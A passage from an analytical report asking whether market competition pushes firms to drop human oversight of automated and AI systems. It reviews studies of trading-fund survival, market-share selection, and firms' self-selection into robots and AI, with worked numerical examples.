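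The sample contained 2,446 funds from 1994 to 2009. Commercial databases had no standard way to separate the two styles, so Arnold and colleagues classified the funds using the funds' own descriptions, their websites and private sources. They classified about 60% as systematic, although the database company put the share at about 80%.

Each year, 16.0% of systematic funds and 21.6% of discretionary ones disappeared from the database. But a fund can disappear without failing, for example when it merges with another or its manager retires. Arnold and colleagues counted a fund as failed only if it had both lost assets and performed badly. By that definition, 10.4% of systematic funds and 12.6% of discretionary ones failed each year. Excluding funds that managed less than $10 million, the rates were 4.1% and 5.9%.

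The difference in disappearances was therefore 5.6 percentage points, of which failures made up only 2.2. Most of the apparent advantage of algorithms came from discretionary funds that stopped reporting for reasons other than failure. Some of these exits may reflect a real disadvantage of relying on people, because a fund built around one trader's judgment may have to close when the trader leaves, whereas another employee can keep running a program. But a fund that closes because its trader retires has not lost to competitors, so its closure is poor evidence of market selection.

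Arnold and colleagues also report that the median systematic fund survived for 12 years and the median discretionary fund for 8. These medians probably come from larger funds with at least two years of returns, which Arnold and colleagues considered more suitable for survival analysis. The medians can't describe all the funds in the sample, because if 16% of systematic funds disappeared every year, half would be gone within four years.

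The two groups also followed different trading strategies. About 87% of the systematic funds followed trends, buying what had been rising and selling what had been falling. *Survival of commodity trading advisors* (Gregoriou, Hübner and colleagues, 2005) found that how long such funds last depends heavily on their strategy. *Performance, Persistence, and Pay* (Krohn, Mende and colleagues, 2017) found that systematic trend followers did significantly better than other futures funds, and that futures funds in general beat their benchmarks when stock markets were in turmoil. The years from 1994 to 2009 included two stock market crashes, so systematic funds may have lasted longer because trend following suited the period. People can follow trends too, so a fairer test would compare algorithms with managers who followed trends in the same markets.

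### How fund databases mislead

Unlike factories in a government census, funds choose whether to appear in the data. Bhardwaj, Gorton and Rouwenhorst (*Fooling Some of the People All of the Time*, 2008) note that the only available performance data come from voluntary reports to private companies, and that funds have incentives to report strategically. A fund that can't advertise to the general public can use a listing to attract investors, so one that starts badly may never apply to be listed.

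Funds that do well at first often join a database later and add their earlier returns, a practice known as backfilling. Suppose 100 systematic and 100 discretionary funds open on the same day, and 40 of each close within two years. The systematic funds all report from the start, but the discretionary ones wait two years and then backfill their histories. The database would contain 100 systematic funds with 40 early closures, and 60 discretionary funds with none. Human judgment would appear to protect funds, even though both styles had the same closure rate. The bias would favor algorithms if the systematic funds had waited instead.

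Arnold and colleagues dealt with backfilling by requiring at least 24 months of returns in their main analysis. In this example, the rule would remove the 40 early closures and correctly make the two styles look equal. But it also limits the analysis to funds that have lasted two years. If dispensing with human judgment is most dangerous in a fund's first months, when its programs have never traded real money, the rule removes the failures that would show this.

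Funds that stop reporting cause the opposite problem, because they may look dead while still trading. The database that Arnold and colleagues used moves a fund to its "graveyard" after three months without a report. Only 435 of the 2,076 funds there had a recorded reason for leaving. For most of the others, Arnold and colleagues had to infer what had happened from falling assets and poor returns, though they also contacted many funds to check. They cite hedge fund research in which the yearly rate of disappearance fell to between 3% and 5% when only liquidations counted.

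The measured rate at which futures funds disappear can depend more on the database than on whether people or algorithms make the trades. According to Arnold and colleagues, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that 27.8% of funds disappeared each year, while another study that also covered recent years but used a different database found about 12%. That gap of almost 16 percentage points is nearly three times the difference between systematic and discretionary funds.

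### How large the differences are

The results are easier to compare as relative differences in exit rates. The table omits the European and Chinese studies because one lacks a direct measure of adoption and the other doesn't cover closures.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and Musick | Non-exporting factories with many technologies, against those with few | 27% lower over five years |
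| Jin and McElheran | Young factories with many computers of their own, against other young factories | 26% higher |
| Jin and McElheran | Young factories with high spending on IT services, against other young factories | 18% lower |
| Jin and McElheran | Older factories with many computers of their own, against other older factories | 15% lower |
| Jin and McElheran | Older factories with high spending on IT services, against other older factories | 27% lower |
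| Arnold and colleagues | Systematic funds against discretionary funds, all disappearances | 26% lower |
| Arnold and colleagues | Systematic funds against discretionary funds, failures only | 17% lower |

Even if automation caused all of these differences, closures alone would change an industry slowly. If an industry started with equal numbers of high-tech and low-tech factories and had no new entrants, high-tech factories would make up about 55% of the survivors after ten years. This assumes the closure rates Jensen and Musick estimated for non-exporters, which were 21% of high-tech and 29% of low-tech factories every five years. Systematic funds that started at half the market would reach about 56% after ten years if only failures counted as closures, and 67% if every disappearance did.

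These calculations leave out changes in market share among the firms that stay open.

### What carries over to AI agents

The studies are reasonable evidence against the idea that automation usually ruins firms. They are much weaker evidence that automation helps firms survive, because better firms automate more. They provide almost no evidence on whether firms survive longer without human oversight.

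Most of the machines also did different work from an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with software. Unlike a welding robot, an agent might decide which customers to refuse. An inspector can reject a bad weld before the part leaves the factory, but when an agent sends a message or changes a live database, a mistake may take effect before anyone checks it. The need for oversight and its cost could therefore be quite different for agents.

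Many firms pay a supplier for access to AI agents and can cancel, as with the rented computing that Jin and McElheran studied, so a young firm that tries an agent risks less money than one that buys machinery. But the comparison covers only the cost of adoption. Rented storage doesn't make decisions such as whether to approve a loan, so the factory data can't show how much a firm risks by leaving an agent's decisions unchecked.

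Systematic funds are the closest precedent, because their programs decide what to buy and sell. But a fund learns almost immediately what its trades have earned or lost, and its investors can withdraw their money if losses continue. Many other businesses learn of their software's mistakes much later, if at all. The programs in the study also followed rules that people had written and tested, while an agent works out many of its own steps. Algorithms could therefore do well in futures trading with little human intervention and still need close supervision elsewhere.

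Another limitation is that a five-year study of firms describes the technology they used at the start. That was acceptable for factory robots, which stay in service for years, but suppliers of AI agents replace their models within months. Funds that have handed their trading to a large language model since ChatGPT came out also have at most four years of history, half the median life of a discretionary fund in the study by Arnold and colleagues.

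Fund data could still support a direct test of oversight. Some systematic managers reserve the right to override their program or switch it off, while others promise investors that they will not interfere. If a database recorded each fund's policy at opening and how often its managers later intervened, researchers could compare funds that all let a program make the decisions and differ only in human oversight.

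## Market shares: do firms with less oversight grow at the expense of others?

A practice can almost vanish from a market without any firm closing, and a study that only tracks closures would miss the change. Suppose firms with strict oversight and firms with lax oversight each start with half of a market. If the strict firms' sales fall by 5% a year and the lax firms' sales rise by 5%, the strict firms will have 27% of the market after ten years and 12% after twenty.

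### The replicator equation

Economists who treat competition as an evolutionary process often describe such shifts with the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory:

*s*ᵢ′ = *s*ᵢ × *W*ᵢ ÷ *W̄*

Here *s*ᵢ is a firm's market share at the start, *s*ᵢ′ is its share at the end, *W*ᵢ is its fitness, and *W̄* is the average fitness of all firms, weighted by their starting shares. In the example, fitness is the factor by which a firm's sales change, 0.95 for strict firms and 1.05 for lax ones. Average fitness in the first year is 1, so the strict firms' share falls from 50% to 47.5%.

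If fitness means growth, the equation is true by definition. It becomes a theory when a researcher measures fitness another way, such as by cost or productivity, and predicts that firms with above-average fitness will gain share. The claim that competition removes human oversight includes the prediction that firms with more human review than average will lose share, because review makes them less fit.

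### Splitting a fall in oversight into its parts

Take three invented insurers that use software to decide claims.

| Insurer | Share before | Share after | Review hours per 100 decisions, before | Review hours per 100 decisions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 10 | 8 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 2 | 2 |

Average review falls from 7.2 hours to 5.9. The Price equation from the first section splits this fall into market selection and change within firms. With market shares, it is easiest to calculate as

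Δ*ō* = Σ Δ*s*ᵢ × *o*ᵢ + Σ *s*ᵢ′ × Δ*o*ᵢ

The first sum, market selection, is −0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = −0.4. The second, change within firms, is 0.45 × (−2) = −0.9. So about 30% of the fall came from customers moving from A to C, and about 70% came from A cutting its own review.

This calculation weights A's cut by its final share. Weighted by A's initial share of 50%, the cut would contribute −1.0, leaving +0.1 that depends on both the cut and the change in A's share. Some economists report this interaction separately. Others split it evenly between selection and change within firms, which here gives −0.35 for selection and −0.95 for change within firms. The choice makes little difference for these insurers, but it changes some published results a great deal.

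If each insurer's market share is its share of all decisions, 5.9 is the number of hours the industry spends per 100 decisions. Many studies use shares of employment instead, which would be a mistake here because an insurer that dismissed its reviewers would employ fewer people and so appear to lose share even if it kept every customer.

Hours also measure the effort put into oversight rather than its effectiveness. With better tools, A's reviewers might correct as many errors in eight hours as they used to in ten.

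### Firms that open and close

The calculation so far assumes that the same firms are present throughout. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, adds separate terms for entry and exit. These compare entering and exiting firms with the industry's initial average, which is 7.2 hours for the insurers.

Suppose that B closes, and a newcomer with one hour of review per 100 decisions takes its 30% of the market. A and C change as before. The average now falls to 4.4 hours, a drop of 2.8:

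change within firms: 0.45 × (−2) = −0.90

selection between A and C: −0.05 × (10 − 7.2) + 0.05 × (2 − 7.2) = −0.40

entry: 0.30 × (1 − 7.2) = −1.86

exit: −0.30 × (6 − 7.2) = +0.36

Oversight fell sharply, mostly because of a newcomer with hardly any reviewers. B's closure raised average oversight, because B reviewed less than the average. A researcher who looked only at closures would therefore conclude that competition was removing a fairly lax firm, and would miss the overall fall.

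### When oversight falls along with something else

Selection can reduce average oversight even if oversight has no effect on growth. Firms that automate more may also review less, and customers may choose them for their low prices or quick answers. As these firms gain market share, average oversight falls.

Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, adapt a method that biologists developed for this problem. For two traits, the change in average oversight due to selection is

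Δ*ō* = β*ₒ* × Var(*o*) + β*ₐ* × Cov(*o*, *a*)

where *o* is a firm's oversight and *a* is its automation degree. β*ₒ* is the selection gradient for oversight, meaning the difference in relative growth that goes with one more unit of oversight among firms with the same automation degree. β*ₐ* is the gradient for automation among firms with the same oversight.

Suppose automation and oversight have a correlation of −0.6 across firms. If each standard deviation of automation goes with 10% faster growth and oversight has no effect, average oversight falls by 0.06 standard deviations a year. If each standard deviation of oversight also goes with 4% faster growth at a given level of automation, average oversight still falls, by 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.02 standard deviations a year. A researcher who compared growth with oversight alone would wrongly conclude that oversight slowed growth.

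Holm and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating 100 firms with three traits each. The growth rule penalized the first trait and rewarded the other two. When the traits were independent, the first one became rarer. When the first two traits had a correlation of 0.95, the average level of the penalized trait rose by 0.08 in one run. The penalty contributed −0.53, the correlation with the second trait +0.50, and a chance correlation with the third +0.11. In an industry with few firms, chance correlations like this could easily hide selection for or against oversight.

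To separate the gradients, a researcher needs firms that break the pattern, such as heavily automated insurers with many reviewers. With a correlation of −0.6, 64% of the variation in oversight remains among equally automated firms. At −0.95, less than 10% would remain, and the study would need far more data. The method also adjusts only for traits the researcher has measured, so an unmeasured trait such as good management could still distort both gradients.

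If only automation attracts customers, a manager can automate, keep the firm's reviewers and still gain share. But if most of the savings from automation come from dismissing reviewers, a manager who keeps them can't gain share by automating. Automated firms that kept their reviewers would then grow more slowly than those that did not, and β*ₒ* would be negative.

### How strongly markets favor productive firms

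The studies below measured how strongly a firm's productivity affects its market share. They usually measured productivity as value added per worker, which is sales minus the cost of inputs other than labor, divided by the number of employees. None estimated a selection gradient for oversight, so their evidence is indirect. It is still useful because the cost of review harms a firm by making it less productive. If productivity hardly affects market share, the cost of review probably doesn't either.

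*Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) used data on Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) studied 36,144 manufacturers: 15,371 in France, 7,296 in Germany, 10,428 in the United Kingdom and 3,049 listed companies in the United States. Both papers split productivity growth into a part due to selection and a part due to change within firms, as in the insurer example.

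The first study reported the interaction separately, while the second split it evenly. The table splits it evenly for both and gives averages across industries for the first study and medians for the second.

| Study | Country and years | Size measured by | Share of productivity growth due to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottazzi and colleagues | Italy, 1991–2004 | Employees | 19% |
| Bottazzi and colleagues | Italy, 1991–2004 | Sales | −41% |
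| Bottazzi and colleagues | France, 1989–2004 | Employees | 21% |
| Bottazzi and colleagues | France, 1989–2004 | Sales | 11% |
| Dosi and colleagues | France, 2000–2007 | Employees | 10% |
| Dosi and colleagues | Germany, 2001–2007 | Employees | −1% |
| Dosi and colleagues | United Kingdom, 2000–2007 | Employees | 6% |
| Dosi and colleagues | United States, 2000–2007 | Employees | 9% |

A negative figure means that share moved toward less productive firms. Without the even split, selection measured by employees would be 41% in Italy and 63% in France, which taken alone could suggest that selection was strong. In every row of the table, most productivity growth came from firms improving themselves. Neither study could measure entry and exit properly, so the figures describe only firms that stayed in the data from one year to the next.

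There are exceptions. Holm cites a study of American manufacturing from 1977 to 1982 in which selection accounted for 85% of productivity growth, with hours worked as the measure of size. But that study followed individual factories, so some of the selection it measured may have been companies moving work between their own sites. Holm's own analysis of Danish firms from 1992 to 2010 tentatively suggests that selection is stronger in recessions. If so, a study of oversight that covered only good years would underestimate the pressure on firms to drop it.

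### Does a productive firm keep growing?

The replicator equation predicts that a firm with a lasting advantage will gain share year after year. Dosi and colleagues tested this by comparing firms' sales growth with their productivity in the same year and the year before. Their estimates imply that, in the median industry, a firm whose productivity rose by 10% relative to its rivals grew about 2% more that year. Afterwards it grew no faster than its rivals, though it was still more productive.

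Differences in productivity accounted for between 14% and 19% of the variation in growth, depending on the country. Almost all of that came from changes in productivity rather than lasting differences between firms. The estimate for changes may itself be too high, because a firm whose sales jump before it hires anyone will record higher productivity. The United States and the United Kingdom showed no stronger selection than France and Germany, although their markets are supposedly more competitive.

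Paying reviewers is a lasting cost. If oversight follows the same pattern, a firm that dismissed its reviewers and became 5% more productive would see a one-time sales gain of about 1% and would not go on to take over the market.

Bottazzi and colleagues found that productive firms earned higher profit margins but hardly grew faster. They wrote that productivity typically accounted for less than 5% of the variation in growth. That figure seems too low, because the index in their tables is already a share of the total variation in growth, and it averages about 12% in both countries. A share of 12% is closer to the later study's figure but still small.

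However, a trait can explain little of the variation in growth and still greatly change market shares, because growth rates differ widely between firms for many other reasons. In the study of four countries, the standard deviation of growth within an industry ranged from about 20% in France to 40% in the United Kingdom. In the example that opened this section, strict firms shrank by 5% a year and lax ones grew by 5%. If the standard deviation of growth were 30%, oversight would explain less than 3% of the variation, but the strict firms would still lose almost half their market share in ten years. The finding that lasting differences in productivity barely affect growth is therefore better evidence of weak selection than the low percentages of variation explained are.

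New firms might face harsher selection, since they have fewer loyal customers and less money in reserve. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed 863 American businesses, all founded in 2004, until 2011. Productivity accounted for 19% to 21% of the variation in their growth, and again nearly all of that came from changes in productivity. Profit as a share of sales accounted for only about 1.4%.

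Even among new firms in the least productive fifth, 93% stayed open in any given year, and 29% of the firms that closed came from the most productive two-fifths. Changes in productivity explained about 20% of the variation in growth in low-tech industries but only 11% in high-tech ones, where a firm may spend years developing a product before it sells much. Many companies built around AI are in this position, so their early market shares may be weak evidence of whether human oversight holds them back.

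### Prices, demand and business partners

Selection may look weak partly because researchers measure fitness badly. Most studies measure output in money, so a firm can look productive because it is efficient or because it charges high prices. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe prices and physical quantities separately. Prices tended to be lower at firms that produced more physical output from their inputs and higher at firms that earned more revenue from their inputs. They concluded that earlier work had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and had underestimated both.

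Oversight could lower efficiency but raise demand. A lender with reviewers handles fewer applications per employee, but borrowers who trust it may accept a higher interest rate. Its revenue per employee could then equal that of a lender without reviewers, and a researcher comparing only revenue would find no difference. With data on both prices and quantities, a researcher could estimate what review costs and what customers will pay for it.

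In an earlier version of the paper, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005) reported that young producers charge less than established ones, so revenue figures understate young producers' efficiency. A newcomer that spent less on reviewers and used the savings to undercut its rivals might therefore look unproductive while taking their customers.

A firm's growth can also depend on its business partners. *Replicator dynamics in value chains* (Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini, 2019) models suppliers whose output rises and falls with their customers' output. In the simulations, a supplier with low fitness could expand because its customer was doing well, while a fitter supplier shrank along with a failing customer. When companies could change partners, selection among suppliers returned.

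For example, one contractor might check every insurance claim by hand and charge more than a rival that checks none. If the insurer that hired the careful contractor advertises well and grows by 20%, the contractor grows too. Researchers studying contractors might then credit the growth to human review, when it came from the insurer's advertising. They can reduce this error by comparing contractors whose clients grew at the same rate.

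Industry statistics also group together firms that don't compete. A maker of racing bicycles and a maker of children's bicycles may share an industry code but few customers. Cantner and colleagues describe a study of a much narrower market, compact cars in Germany. It measured fitness as quality relative to price and found that fitter cars did gain share. Selection may therefore be stronger within real markets than the broad studies suggest, so a test of oversight should compare firms that sell to the same customers.

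### Could AI make selection stronger?

Defenders of the claim can reply that these studies describe markets before recent AI, and that AI will widen the cost differences between firms. For example, if a lender spends $16 to process an application and $4 to review the decision, review adds 25% to the processing cost. If AI cuts the processing cost to $1 and the review still costs $4, review adds 400%.

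But the lender without reviewers still saves only $4, which is 0.04% of a $10,000 loan, and few people would change lenders to save that. The argument is stronger for cheap products, such as answers to routine customer questions, where a few minutes of human checking could cost more than everything else combined.

AI could also make customers quicker to switch. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reports in *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) that AI systems that search for and compare products can make better offers easier to find and intensify competition on price and quality. It also warns that biased rankings could steer customers toward particular suppliers. These systems can compare prices easily, but they have little information about how carefully a firm reviews its machines. A firm whose oversight raises its prices could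 therefore lose more customers without gaining more for the benefits of that oversight.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already widening the productivity gap. In *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) estimate that AI raised productivity by 8.87% at firms that adopted it, while productivity fell by 0.7% at firms that did not. The University of Maryland's *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* covers listed American companies from 2018 to 2024. It finds that productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster at companies whose AI investment rose by one standard deviation more, and that the gains built up over several years.

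A wider productivity gap may not shift market share much. If sales responded to productivity as they did in the four-country study, a gap of about 10% would give adopters a one-time increase in sales of roughly 2%. Adopters that started with half the market would end up with about 50.5%. This estimate is rough because the studies measure productivity differently and AI may change how customers respond.

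Direct evidence on market shares is mixed. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) found that the largest firms' share of sales grew between 2010 and 2018 in industries that invested more in AI. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) repeated the analysis using the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, an additional standard deviation of growth in AI hiring was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points in the top firm's share of its industry's sales. From 2019 to 2025, the corresponding gain was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

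Their explanation is that large firms adopt AI first, because they can better afford the fixed cost, and smaller firms catch up later. In their model, concentration starts to fall once about 15% of firms use AI, and they put current American adoption at about 18%. Firms' markups over cost kept rising with AI hiring in both periods, so AI has not obviously increased competitive pressure on established firms. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) likewise found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, it found opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for already capable ones.

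Concentration is a poor measure of selection, however. If the three insurers' shares changed from 50%, 30% and 20% to 20%, 30% and 50%, every standard measure of concentration would stay the same, even though the strictest insurer would have lost more than half its market share. Firms that adopt robots may also take business from rivals without changing concentration much. None of these studies recorded oversight, so they can't show whether the firms that gained share had fewer people checking their machines.

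### How oversight could disappear without selection

If selection is weak, a firm could keep its reviewers for years without losing many customers, even if they raised its costs. That would count against the version of the claim in which firms must drop oversight to survive.

Oversight could disappear anyway if managers copy one another. If half the firms in an industry are strict, and each year a tenth of the remaining strict firms cut review to their lax rivals' level, only about 17% of firms will be strict after ten years. This could happen without any firm closing or any customer switching firms, in which case a study of closures would find no effect of oversight on survival.

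Change within firms has causes besides copying. Reviewers may grow complacent, or a software supplier may make automatic approval the default for all its customers at once. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 66% of the firms using AI used it to help people with their tasks, while only 2% had cut jobs. Few firms can therefore have dismissed large review teams because of AI, though many could have given reviewers more decisions to check or other work.

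The timing and location of the cuts could help identify their cause. Suppose several regional lenders use the same software, and one halves its review team. If lenders that compete with it for borrowers soon do the same, while similar lenders in other regions do not, competition is a likely cause. If lenders everywhere cut review at the same rate, the software or a management fashion is a more likely cause. Researchers would need to measure oversight at each firm repeatedly, but they could do the study even if no firms closed.

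## Studies that deal with firms choosing their own automation

Firms decide how much to automate and how many reviewers to employ, and the reasons for those decisions may also affect whether they survive. Economists call a cause endogenous if it depends partly on the outcome or on a hidden trait of the firm. Automation and oversight are both endogenous, so a researcher with perfect data on thousands of closures could still conclude that reviewers saved firms that actually survived because of good management.

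### How hidden causes distort a comparison

Good managers may automate more, review more and keep their firms open longer. Suppose half of all lenders are well managed. Of these, 70% review strictly and 3% close each year. Of the badly managed half, 30% review strictly and 8% close. If strictness has no effect, 4.5% of strict lenders close each year, compared with 6.5% of lax ones, because most strict lenders are well managed. Even if strict review raised every strict lender's risk of closing by a fifth, only 5.4% of them would close. A researcher who ignored management would then conclude that strict review protected firms, even though it made them more likely to close.

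Rising demand can instead make automation look more helpful than it is. A firm with growing sales can afford new software and has more work for it to do. The sales keep the firm in business, but a researcher may credit the software. If the firm also gave each reviewer more decisions to check, the researcher may conclude that it survived because it reviewed each decision less.

A third problem is that failing firms may dismiss reviewers shortly before they close. Suppose 40 of 1,000 lenders run out of cash and close, and 30 of those dismiss their reviewers in their last months. Ten healthy lenders also dismiss theirs. Three-quarters of the lenders without reviewers then close, compared with about 1% of the others, even if no lender closed for lack of review. The opposite can also happen, when a firm hires reviewers after a costly machine error and the damage from that error ruins it.

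| What happens | Automation looks | Oversight looks |
|---|---|---|
| Good managers automate more and review more | Too protective | Too protective |
| Growing firms automate and review less per decision | Too protective | Too harmful |
| Failing firms dismiss reviewers | Little affected | Too protective |
| Firms hire reviewers after a costly error | Little affected | Too harmful |

Nobody knows in advance which of these biases is largest, so a simple comparison could be wrong in either direction. Measuring oversight a year or two before closure, as suggested earlier, reduces the bias from last-minute dismissals but not the bias from good management.

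### Adopters were different before they adopted

There is strong evidence that firms self-select into automation. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) traces employment back to 1978 at the workplaces of American firms that told the Census Bureau whether they used robots, AI and other technologies between 2016 and 2018. Among workplaces that opened between 1977 and 1984, those of future robot users started 24% larger than others. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, employment at robot users' workplaces also grew 11% more than at others. Robots became common in the United States only in the late 1990s, so they can't explain most of that lead. The workplaces of firms that later used AI were also ahead decades earlier.

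Cost is one likely reason. In *Automation and the Workforce* (2022), an earlier paper on the same survey, Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues reported that only 3.2% of firms used AI and 2% used robots. Many of the others said the technology didn't suit their business. When it did suit them, firms most often named high cost as the obstacle.

In *Robots and firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2019) measured the similar pattern among Spanish manufacturers mentioned earlier, using a yearly survey of about 1,900 firms. Among firms that had no robots when they joined the survey, those in the top quarter for output were 15 percentage points more likely to adopt robots later than those in the bottom quarter. Firms with a larger share of university graduates were less likely to adopt, perhaps because robots could do less of their work. Adopters therefore differed from other firms in the kind of work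 they did as well as in their success.

Among the Spanish firms, those that had adopted robots by 1998 increased employment by more than 50% between 1998 and 2016, while those that never did cut it by more than 20%. But this simple comparison covers only about 100 firms, all of which stayed in the survey for 27 years, and the difference in employment also reflects every other advantage the adopters had.

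### Comparing trends before and after adoption

A common remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in firms that automated with the change in firms that did not. This removes lasting differences between the two groups, such as the adopters' larger size. But it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without automation, which is wrong if adopters were already growing faster.

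In the American data, employment at robot users' workplaces grew 0.8 percentage points a year faster than elsewhere from 1978 to 1998, and 0.4 points faster from 1999 to 2018. The later lead is therefore not enough to show that robots helped. If the earlier lead would otherwise have continued, robots slowed employment growth by 0.4 points a year. But the lead might have shrunk even without robots, since large firms' growth often slows. Acemoglu and colleagues did not know when each firm adopted robots, and every firm in their sample was still open at the end, so their data can't show whether adopters close less often.

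Koch and colleagues tried to make the Spanish groups more alike by giving more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in sales, growth, productivity and other traits. They then compared each firm with its own past and estimated that robots raised output by almost 25% and employment by more than 10% within four years.

Koch and colleagues also checked whether firms that would be using robots four years later already had higher output than expected. Without the reweighting, their output was about 7.7% higher. With it, their output was 7.5% higher, but the difference was no longer statistically significant because the margin of error had grown. Koch and colleagues took the loss of significance as a sign that they had dealt with self-selection reasonably well, but a 7.5% head start would be almost a third of the effect they attribute to robots. A second method, which adjusted for the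 firms' earlier traits, reduced the head start to 4.8%.

### Testing a method on simulated firms

Nobody knows how a real adopter would have done without robots, so researchers can't check such estimates against the true effect unless they simulate the data. In *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Agyekum (2026) simulated 20,000 firms, gave AI a known effect on their productivity, and let firms with hidden advantages adopt it more often. Firms in the simulation also closed after bad luck. Agyekum then analyzed the data as if the true effect were unknown.

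AI raised adopters' productivity by about 8.2%. Both a simple difference-in-differences comparison and a more elaborate one gave estimates within about 0.2 percentage points of that figure. Simple comparisons could still be inaccurate for real firms, because Agyekum made self-selection fairly weak and expects it to be stronger in practice.

Other results were less accurate. Agyekum had built in a benefit that levels off as firms become more exposed to AI, but the analysis recovered only about 70% of the leveling off, partly because some of the weakest firms had closed and dropped out of the data.

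Tests for earlier differences in trends also sometimes gave wrong results in the simulations. When the groups had the same trend, one common test wrongly found a difference in 6 of 30 simulations, where one or two would be normal. Another version, with fewer false alarms, missed a real difference in 3 of 10. The simulations were few, but they suggest that passing such a test, as the Spanish study did, is only moderate evidence that the groups were comparable.

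A researcher studying oversight could run the same kind of check by simulating well-managed firms that review more and failing firms that dismiss their reviewers, with a known effect of review on closure. If the method missed a handicap built into the simulation, the researcher would have little reason to trust it on real firms. The simulation should also let firms take customers from one another, which Agyekum's firms do not do.

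### When automation harms the comparison group

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers active from 2010 to 2015. It used customs records, tax files, a government survey and suppliers' client lists to identify 598 that had bought robots. These were about 1% of the firms but employed 20% of the workers. Compared with similar firms in the same industry and area, adopters increased value added by about 20% and employment by about 11%. Further adjustments for size, machinery and type of workforce, reported in the online appendix, reduced these figures to about 17% and 9%.

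Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo then looked at robot adopters' competitors. For each firm, they calculated adopters' share of the markets it sold in. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5% and its value added by 2.1%, although the fall in value added could be due to chance. They estimated that adopters' gains raised total manufacturing employment by 0.7% and competitors' losses lowered it by 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%. The net fall was about 1.2% when they compared firms within broader industries.

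The French sample contains only firms that stayed active throughout, so it can't show whether robots drove competitors out of business. In the Spanish data, which include firms that closed, Koch and colleagues found that firms without robots were more likely to close as robots spread through their industry. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs. Koch and colleagues also estimated that two-thirds of the productivity gains from robots came from improvements inside adopting firms and one-third from workers moving to those firms.

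These two studies are some of the best evidence that market selection can work against firms that don't automate. But they concern industrial robots, and neither recorded whether anyone checked the machines' work.

Competitors harmed by automation also make a poor comparison group. Suppose 5% of firms close each year before anyone automates. Half then automate and take customers from the rest. Adopters still close at a rate of 5% a year, but the rate for the others rises to 8%. A difference-in-differences estimate would imply that automation prevents three closures a year per 100 adopters, when it actually prevents none and causes three per 100 competitors.

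Whether this is an error depends on the question. The gap between 5% and 8% correctly shows which firms are winning, which is what matters for market selection. But it is a wrong estimate of what would happen if every firm automated, because adopters would no longer have weaker rivals to take customers from. To measure the effect on adopters alone, a researcher needs comparison firms that don't compete with them, such as similar lenders in another region.

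### Separating robots from rising demand

The French adopters employed more people, but strong demand could have led them both to hire and to buy robots. In *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of robots from that of demand, using data on 57,110 French manufacturers between 1994 and 2013, of which 859 imported robots. Employment was about 11% higher once a firm had started importing robots, after adjusting for its industry and lasting traits. But importers had already been growing faster than other firms for five years before their first purchase, and the difference in growth faded afterwards.

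Bonfiglioli and colleagues measured how exposed each firm was to robots instead of comparing importers with other firms. They multiplied the share of the firm's 1994 jobs that robots could do by how heavily other firms in its industry used robots at the start of the period. Later demand could not have changed either number.

Employment fell at exposed firms. Employment growth at a firm where robots could do 52% of the jobs lagged growth at one where they could do 20%, by 0.36 percentage points a year more in an industry well suited to robots than in one poorly suited to them. The association between robots and employment thus changed from positive to negative. Exposed firms also became more productive per worker, but their sales did not clearly rise, which fits the weak link between productivity and growth in the market share studies.

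The negative employment result has weaknesses. If exposure reduces employment because firms buy robots, the effect should be smaller among firms that never imported any. But when Bonfiglioli and colleagues dropped all the importers, the estimate stayed the same. The remaining firms may have bought robots from French suppliers, which import data would miss, or lost business to competitors with robots. Exposure might also reflect something else, such as routine factory work that was vulnerable to foreign competition. The employment effect lost statistical significance when they included other lifting and welding machinery or used American robot data.

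### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to account for firms choosing whether to use AI, in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the US Census Bureau to ask factories about their use of AI in 2021, and analyzed data from about 28,500 factories. This was before ChatGPT, so AI here means systems such as machine vision that spots defects or software that predicts when equipment will fail. About 23% of American factories used some form of AI.

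To measure AI use, McElheran and colleagues recorded whether each factory used AI in six areas, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether it used particular technologies, such as self-driving vehicles. They standardized each answer, added up the results and standardized the total to get an index in which one unit is one standard deviation of AI use.

An index built this way gives more weight to rare uses. A use found in 2% of factories adds almost three times as much to the total as one found in 20%. The index differs from the automation degree because a factory with several unusual AI tools could score higher than one that leaves most of its decisions to a single common tool. It also doesn't measure whether people check the AI's output.

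McElheran and colleagues first used ordinary regression to compare factories, adding controls at each step. The table shows the difference in value added that was associated with one standard deviation more AI use.

| Adjusted for | Difference in value added |
|---|---|
| Other data analysis tools | +10.2% |
| The above, plus computers and cloud computing | +8.1% |
| The above, plus size, industry, energy use and belonging to a larger firm | +0.6% |
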